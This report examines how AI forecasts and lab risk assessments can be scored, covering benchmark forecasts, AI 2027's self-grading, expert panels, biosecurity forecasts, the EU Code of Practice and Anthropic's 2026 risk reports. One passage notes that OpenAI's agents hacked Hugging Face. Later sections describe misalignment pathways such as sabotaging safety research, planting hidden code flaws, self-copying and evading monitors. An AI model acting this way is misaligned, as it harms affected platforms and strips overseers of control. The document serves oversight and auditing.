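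Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple baselines, predicting no change and extending the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. On the AI benchmarks, though, predicting no change would have been very inaccurate. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat extending the trend. A client should therefore ask for forecasts from several people and compare them with the trend.

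The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on long-run risks to believe, but it found no significant correlation between short-run accuracy and estimates of those risks. With only 38 questions, it could have missed a modest correlation. For now, though, a supplier's good record on benchmarks gives a client little reason to trust its estimate of extinction risk. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

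### One year ahead

A shorter-range test suggests that good one-year forecasts of benchmarks are possible. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
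| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On all five benchmarks, the median forecast was closer to the result than the starting score was, though only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified. The largest miss was on Cybench, which tests hacking. Forecasting a benchmark score also requires forecasting what companies will publish, and some forecasters had expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

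The forecasters did worse on questions about the wider world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, which explains part of the error. Many also assumed revenue would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. The forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem. The result was about 0.6%, up from about 0.4%, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer.

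The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI's own rating of how dangerous its models were would rise for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, giving the forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Nobody could score a fourth forecast, about persuasion, because OpenAI removed that category.

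Half of these forecasters expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Those who gave earlier dates forecast 2025 about as accurately as those who gave later ones, so this survey also doesn't help readers choose between long-run views.

Clients can now also compare paid forecasts with forecasts made by AI. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI systems equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions, and are much cheaper and faster than a team of superforecasters. It is still unclear how well they handle less traditional questions, such as conditional ones. A supplier that can't beat such a system on traditional questions over a year or two is probably not worth its fee.

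### AI 2027, graded by its authors

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI companies automating their own coding and reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its authors included many concrete predictions so that they could check them later. They published the first results in February 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each predicted quantity, they estimated the actual pace of progress relative to the scenario. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

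OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion the scenario predicted. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025, well short of the predicted 85%. A leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

The overall grade depends a lot on how the authors combined the results. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while treating the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. This choice lowered their grade, so it doesn't look self-serving, but a paid supplier with the same freedom could choose the higher average. A client can prevent this by setting the weights before the results are known.

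Even a forecast of a seemingly clear number can be graded in two ways. The AI Futures Project forecast how quickly the length of coding tasks that AI could complete would grow. Actual growth was 1.04 times the pace of one version of the forecast, but 0.66 times the pace of the line the group had published, which contained an error. The group also thinks it may have graded its prediction about how much AI speeds up AI research too harshly. It explained in a reply that its estimate for early 2025 was too high, so progress from the true starting point looked slow.

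The scenario's grade improved as more data came in. In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, put progress at around 75% of the scenario's pace, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) re-evaluated it at 70% to 90%. This grading was possible because the scenario has the kind of detail that Wack's successors distrust. Most scenarios contain too few dates and numbers for anyone to tell whether events are moving faster or slower than they predicted.

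The authors also judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on schedule, but those are weaker evidence. They admit that a passage about how companies train their models was already true when they wrote it.

Predictions about politics and industry have generally held up less well than predictions about technology. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the technical forecasts in Kokotajlo's earlier essay *What 2026 Looks Like* held up, while the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reviews *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, and finds three major predictions on track and one clearly wrong. The wrong one was that open-source models would fade. Governments often want forecasts about these political and industrial questions.

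### A panel that progress overtook

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. In the first results, from 339 experts, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The best score was already 94% in September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

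Todd, who was on the panel and also forecast too low, blames part of his error on reading benchmark scores as if equal steps were equally hard. A rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. A better method is to extend the trend in the odds, meaning the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved. Between November 2024, when FrontierMath came out, and December 2025, the best score went from 2% to 40.7%, so the odds rose from about 0.02 to 0.69, or 34-fold in 13 months. Another nine months at that rate would multiply them by 34^(9/13), or about 11.5, giving odds of 7.9 and a score of 89%. Anyone could have made that forecast in January 2026. (It is easier to choose the right method in hindsight, and the answer depends on the starting point. Measured from the 24% that o3 reached in December 2024, the same method gives only about 55%.)

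The panel made the same kind of error on coding. In late 2025 the median expert forecast that AI would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that 33% meant solving five problems out of 15, so a single problem moves the score by almost seven points. A client should avoid forecasting questions that depend on so few problems.

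In a spring 2026 survey, the experts predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Their median prediction was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Experts have changed their long-run views much less than these surprises might suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts from 2025 and 2026 of how important AI will be by 2040. On a ten-level scale with electricity at level 8, experts moved from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. The median expert still did not expect AGI until 2050. Such small changes may be reasonable, because a system can do well on tests long before it changes the economy. Todd notes that most forecasters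 correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now.

### Solved, but not yet resolved

The panel's best-known forecast concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical questions, of which mathematicians had solved one. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve another by 2027, about 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers in which the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054.

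On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which he had found with the company's model Claude. He wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checkers. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem.

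The forecast for 2027 will nevertheless almost certainly resolve as "no". Under the panel's rules, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, says so. The institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. The superforecaster Dan Mayland gave 2% for 2027 because a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025, as he explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, well above the panel.

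An expert who gave 10% for 2027 will therefore get a squared gap of 0.01, as if AI had made no such advance. Under the ordinary meaning of "solve", the gap would be 0.81. The forecast for 2030 could also be scored as if there had been no advance, because the one earlier prize, for the Poincaré conjecture, came seven years after publication, and a similar delay would last until 2033.

A question about government action had a similar problem. In a survey in the summer of 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count because the question covered only first releases, and Anthropic had already released both models.

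Clear resolution criteria prevent arguments about the score, but they don't guarantee that the score measures what the client cares about. A client could ask both whether the event will happen, as judged by a named panel, and whether it will be officially recognized. The gap between the two answers would show how much of a low forecast came from the requirement for official recognition.

### When a vote share isn't a probability

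Critics found a different fault in the panel's question about overall progress. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for actual progress. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. Murphy and colleagues first reported this predicted share of the panel as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

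The share of experts expected to call progress rapid is different from the probability that it will be rapid. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid, should answer 23%. So should an expert who sees a 23% chance of progress so rapid that everyone would call it rapid, and otherwise expects nobody to. A planner would want to know which of them is right.

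Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute changed the wording in its paper and announcement after a commenter called titotal explained the error. Its report now gives 23% as the expected share of panellists.

Critics also objected that even the "slow" description assumes considerable progress, such as AI handling about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. Experts who expected less had no option that matched their view. One of the report's authors replied that the experts only had to pick the closest match, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow description. Because people disagree so much about what AI can do now, the answers are weaker evidence about the future than they seem. Critics could find these faults because the institute had published the question, whereas a private client would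 need its own outside reader to find them.

### Forecasts of biological risk

Forecasts of harm are harder to test than forecasts of benchmarks. In a study released in 2025, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

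Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025, according to tests with the research group SecureBio. The experts also expected safeguards to help a great deal. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if, in that same scenario, AI companies also made their safeguards hard to bypass and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

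It would take centuries of outcomes to show whether 0.3% or 1.5% is right, but a client can check whether forecasters stand by their conditional forecasts when the condition comes true. Here they seem not to have done so. In a later survey, after o3 passed the test, the median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The second survey had a different panel, which may simply have disagreed with the first, or the first panel may have imagined a much more capable AI than the one that passed. Either way, a client who raised its estimate to 1.5% when the news came would have been relying on an estimate the second panel did not share.

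The later survey, which Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe, also compared forecasts with a real experiment. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory, with the necessary materials but minimal instructions. It randomly allowed some of them to use the internet and others to use both the internet and AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless kind of virus often used in research. Before the results were in, 77 forecasters predicted what percentage of each group would complete all three:

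| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

These percentages are success rates, so the effect of AI is the difference between the columns. The median forecasts imply that AI would more than double the novices' success rate, but in the trial it made no detectable difference.

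If the groups were of nearly equal size, the actual results correspond to five successes among 76 people without AI and four among 77 with it. If the true success rate without AI were 12%, as forecast, a group of that size would have five or fewer successes about 9% of the time, so that forecast may have been reasonable. If the true rate with AI were 27%, as forecast, the chance of four or fewer successes would be less than one in 100,000, so the error in that forecast is more serious.

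Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, and virologists were furthest away. But virologists were closer than superforecasters on the relative effect of AI, which the experiment was meant to measure. They expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, while superforecasters expected AI to double it. Both comparisons are uncertain because there were only 17 virologists.

Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a test, then overestimated how much AI would help novices in the lab. These mistakes are compatible because a model can give an expert who knows what to ask an excellent answer about a failed experiment, while a novice may not ask the question or may contaminate the cells anyway. A client who raised every AI forecast because forecasters had underestimated AI's benchmark results would have made the error about novices worse.

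The same distinction matters for the AI Digest survey. Epoch AI took OpenAI's higher biological rating as a sign that forecasters had underestimated how much AI helps non-experts. But a company's decision to raise a rating doesn't measure what novices can do. The laboratory trial did measure this and found no benefit, though it covered only beginners using models from mid-2025.

Learning the results changed the forecasters' estimates only slightly. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast of a major outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also said they would put the risk at 0.7% if a 2026 trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. Yet their median estimate had been only 0.3% when they expected a success rate of 27% with AI. These answers are hard to reconcile, even though medians can hide differences between people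 and the forecasters had expected a success rate above 5% without AI. A client can check a report for such inconsistencies as soon as it arrives.

Forecasts of smaller harms are easier to test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that its expert panel's median estimate was a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The panel gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Together these estimates imply roughly a 15% chance by 2031. For a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2030, the panel gave 0.08% if AI progress was slow and 1% if it was rapid, and probabilities that small are almost impossible to test against events.

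### Forecasts of AGI

Nobody has a scored record of forecasting when AGI will arrive, the question many clients care about most. Sarma and colleagues, in their review for RAND, stress that no forecast of AGI has yet resolved. They also doubt that skill on short-term, well-defined questions carries over to long-term, vague ones, and say there is no evidence on how much weight to give AI researchers compared with skilled forecasters. They cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI that found experts' forecasts indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

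Sarma and colleagues' concerns about independence apply to some of the results above. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. Sarma and colleagues also point out that single teams built most of the influential models of AI progress, that outsiders have rarely tried to reproduce them, and that forecasters and AI companies move in the same social circles. They want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations they study, though AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote the first draft of their report, which the human researchers then checked and revised.

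A client can still learn something from how a forecaster's dates change. A forecaster who expects to move her estimate earlier next year should move it now. One large revision may be a fair response to news, but several in a row in the same direction suggest that she keeps reacting too slowly. Sarma and colleagues rate the shift towards earlier dates as one of the more robust signals about AGI, because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models. The shift also suggests that forecasters as a group have been slow to learn. *AI 2027* looks better on this measure, because its forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and then about a year and a half earlier in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

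Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single date. Governments prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on its probability, and Sarma and colleagues think officials should prepare for the early arrival of AGI in the same way. This is sensible advice about whether to have a plan, but it is less helpful for deciding how much to spend on one, because a government with a limited budget has to compare AGI with pandemics and wars, which requires at least a rough probability.

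The same report recommends agreeing on triggers for rethinking a plan, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. If each trigger had a date and a probability, it could serve as one of the short-term questions that Scoblic and Tetlock want attached to scenarios. A client could then score the forecasts long before anyone knows when AGI will arrive.

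## What the AI risk assessments of labs and agencies contain that can be scored

Developers that have signed the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI already have to forecast one kind of trigger. For each major risk, they must define measurable systemic risk tiers, which are levels of danger based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be one that the model hasn't reached. Under Measure 1.1, each developer then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

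### Forecasts the EU already requires

The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer has to explain its assumptions. A distribution is easy to score. Suppose a developer gives a 20% chance of passing the tier by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2027 and 80% by the end of 2028, and one of its models passes in September 2027. Treating each date as a yes-or-no forecast gives squared errors of 0.04, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.11. If no model had passed by the end of 2028, the average would have been 0.31.

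A bare range such as "2027 to 2029" is harder to score, because it doesn't include how likely the developer thinks those dates are. Even a single date can be unclear. Under the Code, developers state when they "reasonably foresee" passing the tier. A lawyer might take this to mean the earliest date a careful company should prepare for, and a forecaster might take it to mean the date by which the developer has an even chance of passing the tier. In the example above, the lawyer could answer 2026 and the forecaster would answer the end of 2027.

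The developer also has a lot of control over the outcome, since it defines the tiers, picks the tests and decides when to train the next model. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its safety policy since the previous report. Such changes may have good reasons, but if a developer has forecast when it will pass a threshold and then changes that threshold, somebody has to keep judging the forecast by the old definition. The AI Digest survey similarly lost a question when OpenAI dropped its persuasion category.

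Developers send the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it. The public may get only a summary, so a company may have made a timeline even if its published framework has none. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Office to keep what it receives confidential. Under a recital in the Code, information about future developments "will be understood as subject to change".

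The recital seems fair, because a company that cancels a training run hasn't misled anyone. The Office can still keep the original estimate and compare it with what happened. Developers must also review their frameworks at least once a year and record what they changed, when and why. The Office should then have a dated history of each company's forecasts, which is more than most clients have.

A less noticed clause in Measure 4.1 comes close to an outcome standard. It has developers add a safety margin for uncertainties when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and one of its examples is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". For instance, if a company's models had reached the last three tiers six months earlier than forecast, it could prepare its safeguards for the next tier six months before the forecast date. It can only do this if it has kept its old forecasts and checked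 them.

### Pooling the forecasts

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list. The signatories meet in a Taskforce chaired by the AI Office. In March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute presented to the Taskforce, which discussed pooled, anonymised forecasts that companies would make twice a year.

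Pooling forecasts would let companies contribute without revealing their plans to rivals, and the median of several forecasts is usually more accurate than a single one. The Code already lets developers take account of forecasts they produce jointly. But companies define their tiers differently, so a pooled date for "the next tier" would mean little. They would need to answer the same questions, such as ones about scores on an independent test. If the forecasts were anonymous, the Office also couldn't tell which company forecasts well unless it could see the individual answers.

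Even without anonymity, the Office would learn slowly. If eight companies each forecast a date for each of the four risks the Code singles out (chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation), the Office would have 32 forecasts. It would learn much less from them than from 32 independent forecasts, because a general acceleration in AI would make most of them wrong together.

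CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* summarises the meeting of 17 July and mentions no decision on forecasts. The AI Office discussed how companies could learn about risks by analysing how people use a model after release. The same usage data could also help with scoring, since it would show whether a developer's short-run forecasts of misuse were right.

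### What enforcement has changed

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Commission can now demand documents, get access to models, require companies to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For companies that signed the Code, the Commission says it will focus on whether they follow it.

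This makes it riskier to leave a forecast out, but not to get one wrong. A signatory breaks its promise if its framework contains no timeline, but it still follows the Code if it gives a well-argued date and misses it by three years.

The Commission has also started to ask about outcomes. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and how they had changed their risk assessments in response. The same issue describes an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and say they want the EU to be able to verify them.

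To score incident forecasts, the Office needs a reliable count of incidents. In one of this year's best-known cases, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. If companies don't have to report some kinds of incident, a forecast that few will happen could look accurate only because nobody recorded them.

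Companies are also difficult to compare because, as GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds, developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk. American investors had the same trouble with credit ratings until the SEC required a standard table. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, proposes starting with a public classification of judgement calls, such as what counts as safe, which test result is conclusive and when to stop testing. The classification would make those choices visible without dictating them. That would help an auditor, because a company that stops testing as soon as it gets a reassuring result will tend to understate the risk.

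The lead drafters of the Code's safety chapter wrote that it is "nobody's job" at the regulator, the AI Office, to follow the frontier of AI and think about what it means for the Office's work. They recommended a foresight unit staffed by technical experts. Such a unit could also score the companies' forecasts.

### One company's ratings over five months

The Code is more permissive about how developers estimate the risk itself than about how they estimate the date. Measure 3.4 requires them to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can use a score such as "moderate" or a pairing such as "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". They can also give a range of percentages and a range of damages in euros.

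Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed risk assessments in the industry, and it mostly uses words. These are its ratings in 2026 for catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means an AI acting on aims its developers didn't intend:

| Document | Rating |
|---|---|
| Update for Mythos Preview, April | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| System card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June | "Low" in the summary, "very low" in the body |
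| Risk report, August | Low |
| System card for Opus 5.5, September | Low |

Anthropic (2026) corrected the June summary to "very low" on 25 June. Both terms had appeared in the same document, which suggests that even the people who use them don't distinguish sharply between them.

Weeks later Anthropic did change the rating to "low". It said it had become more uncertain after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic added in August that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", and concludes that the company was responding to uncertainty and not to new evidence. That distinction is hard to maintain, because a company that becomes less sure its own models are safe after news about models' behaviour is treating the news as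 evidence. Readers can't tell how much the estimate moved. Going from "very low" to "low" could mean going from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 0.1% to 5%, and a company should prepare very differently in those two cases.

### Inside the August risk report

The August report is 186 pages long and covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026, including an unreleased one called Model 2 that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Outsiders can't test Model 2, so they depend on the company's account of it.

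*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an online commentary, explains that Anthropic's report lists eight ways a misaligned model could do catastrophic damage, such as sabotaging safety research, planting hidden flaws in code or copying itself to outside computers. The report then separates misalignment that Anthropic has already seen from misalignment it hasn't detected, and divides the undetected misalignment into the kind that would show up almost everywhere and the kind that would appear only in particular situations. For each type, the risk is the product of three factors, which are roughly how likely the misalignment is to exist, how likely it is to lead to serious harm, and how likely Anthropic is to fail to stop it.

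This structure is useful because it shows which assumptions matter, but the report rates the factors in words, which can't be multiplied. For misalignment that Anthropic has already observed, the ratings are high, low and low. The report fits a reading in which "high" means 100% and "low" means 20%, which makes the product 4%. It also fits one in which "low" means 1%, which makes the product 0.01%, or 400 times smaller.

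The same problem affects the way arguments combine. Anthropic concludes that severe, widespread and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely", and supports this with four arguments. Two of them are meant to show that it is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Suppose that each argument, taken alone, would reduce an even chance to 20% in the "unlikely" cases and 35% in the "somewhat unlikely" ones. If the four are independent, together they reduce it to

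odds of 0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.25 ≈ 0.018, or a chance of about 1.8%,

and "very unlikely" is a fair summary. If they are four descriptions of the same evidence, the chance stays near 20%.

The report's claims seem to overlap. According to the commentary, much of the report depends on its first claim, that the models probably can't undermine the company's oversight without leaving traces. If that is wrong, finding no signs of misalignment in earlier models, in training or in tests is less reassuring.

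### Which of the claims could turn out wrong

Hardly any of the main claims in these documents come with a date. Most describe a model as it is now, and the question is who could discover that the description is false. The table sorts some of them, from the August report and from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5:

| Claim | What would show that it is wrong | Who could tell |
|---|---|---|
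| Opus 5.5 matches or beats Mythos 5.1 on the company's published cyber tests | Running the tests again | Anyone with both models and the tests |
| AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's development | Internal records of progress | Staff, or a reviewer with inside access |
| If a model repeatedly attempted something harmful, monitoring would probably catch it | Staged attempts that go unnoticed | Staff, or a reviewer with inside access |
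| Severe, widespread and undetected misalignment is very unlikely | Finding some | Possibly nobody |
| The eight pathways cover the risk well enough | Serious harm by another route | Nobody beforehand |

The claim about monitoring is the most promising for an auditor. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably have to make many attempts, that many of these would be monitored, and that catching one would probably be enough to stop the rest. If monitors detect 30% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one in ten is 97%. A tester could stage a few hundred attempts to measure the actual detection rate and check whether monitors miss the same kind of attempt every time. If they do, repeated attempts of that kind would not raise the chance of catching one.

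Claims about capability could easily become proper forecasts. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives results from a test of whether models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic could state now, with probabilities, what its best model will score by next summer. That forecast could be scored long before Anthropic learns whether automated research leads to catastrophe.

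The claim about doubling is harder to score than it looks, because it compares Anthropic's actual pace with the pace it would have had without AI, which nobody can observe. A reviewer would have to fix a baseline in advance, such as the trend before the company's staff used AI much.

### Errors that came to light without a catastrophe

Some parts of these assessments have already turned out to be wrong or poorly supported, although no catastrophe has tested them.

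The clearest case concerns biological weapons. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against misuse for such weapons had not covered some of its traffic for eleven months. The Next Web's headline puts that traffic at 133 million chats with contractors. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report, the company had not noticed the gap earlier and retrospectively revised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapon. As far as anyone knows, nobody was harmed, so a standard based on whether harm occurred would have counted the earlier rating as a success. But an inspector with access could have checked in an afternoon whether the filters were running.

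In April, Anthropic had also reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not consider them a great danger at that level of capability, but said this level of rigour would be insufficient for more capable future models.

Outside reviewers can test the reasoning. Anthropic's February 2026 report rated the risk from AI automating research as very low. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part with access to some non-public material. It had several significant objections to the argument's rigour and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR was judging the report by a process standard. A badly supported rating can still be correct, and a regulator can't learn from the review what the rating should have been. By August the rating was "low", and according to rud.is there was noticeably less conviction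 behind it, because the company's best tests had become too easy to measure how capable its models are.

As an unusual internal check, Anthropic also gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to its internal documents, code and Slack messages, and asked it whether the draft report misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and began with a note about the conflict of interest. A fast reader with that access could catch many factual mistakes, such as a filter that is switched off. The review is much weaker evidence about misalignment, because a misaligned model shouldn't be relied on to report it.

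Events elsewhere can count against a claim too. One of the four arguments above draws on experiments in which Anthropic trained models to misbehave. The misbehaviour wasn't subtle, so the company expects it would notice unintended misbehaviour. The commentary says Anthropic became less confident in this argument after the Hugging Face incident. It would be useful if companies named such events in advance and said how much each would change their estimate.

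### The case for using words

Developers have legitimate reasons for not putting numbers on these risks. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind these reports consider, so there is no past frequency on which to base an estimate. The evidence is a mixture of test scores, experiments and staff judgement, and a figure such as 0.4% would make it look more precise than it is. The commentary describes many of Anthropic's arguments as "hand-wavy", but raises the possibility that this is unavoidable with unknown risks. Companies may also worry that a published probability of catastrophe would be quoted in headlines or in court.

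The worry about publicity is no reason to withhold numbers from a regulator that keeps them confidential. Canada's intelligence analysts wrote probabilities in their internal drafts but gave clients only the words. Developers worried about precision can easily give ranges instead. A range of "between 0.1% and 1% a year" shows a lot of uncertainty but still rules out 5%, while "low" may not rule out anything.

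### Putting numbers on each step

The most developed alternative comes from SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk management. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) objects that companies' frameworks set thresholds for what models can do but don't measure the resulting risk. It proposes six steps for estimating that risk, which a hypothetical ransomware example can illustrate.

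The analysts start by choosing a scenario, which consists of a type of attacker, a target and a method. In this case, criminal groups attack hospitals by sending staff deceptive emails. The analysts then break the scenario into quantities that people can estimate: the number of groups, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.

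Next they estimate these quantities for a world with little or no AI. Say there are 100 groups, each making five attempts a year. Half of the attempts get past the email filter, 40% of those reach the hospital's main systems, and 10% of those end in a ransom or a shutdown. An attempt therefore succeeds 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 2% of the time. If a success costs $1 million, the expected damage is

100 × 5 × 0.02 × $1 million = $10 million a year.

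The analysts then pick indicators of AI's abilities, such as scores on a hacking benchmark, and ask experts how each quantity would change if a model reached a certain score. The experts might say that attempts would double to ten per group and that the three stages would succeed 60%, 50% and 20% of the time. Then 6% of attempts would succeed, and the expected damage would be $60 million a year, six times the earlier figure, even though no single change is dramatic.

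Murray and colleagues collect the estimates with the IDEA protocol. Each expert answers alone, discusses the others' answers, and then answers again in private. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each quantity. A computer then draws a value from each range and multiplies the values together, repeating this thousands of times to produce a distribution of possible damage instead of a single figure.

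If the 90% range for each of the four main quantities spans a factor of ten, the range for their product spans a factor of 100 when the errors are independent. If the same optimism or pessimism affects every answer, that factor approaches 10,000. The method still makes disagreements easier to locate. Two experts whose totals differ tenfold may find that they disagree only about how many groups will try to attack.

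Long qualitative arguments have a similar weakness that is easier to overlook. Murray and colleagues note that a confident conclusion requires extreme confidence in every claim it rests on. If a conclusion needs eight independent claims and each is 95% certain, all eight hold only 66% of the time. Being 95% sure of the conclusion would require being 99.4% sure of each claim. Anthropic's argument is stronger than this because some of its claims act as backups for others, but without numbers a reader can't work out how much stronger.

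### Scoring a risk model

Murray and colleagues think numerical models will improve faster because they are easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts ten times the usual damage and the yearly figures don't change, its makers know they have to review it. They could avoid that review if they had predicted only that AI would "significantly" increase damage.

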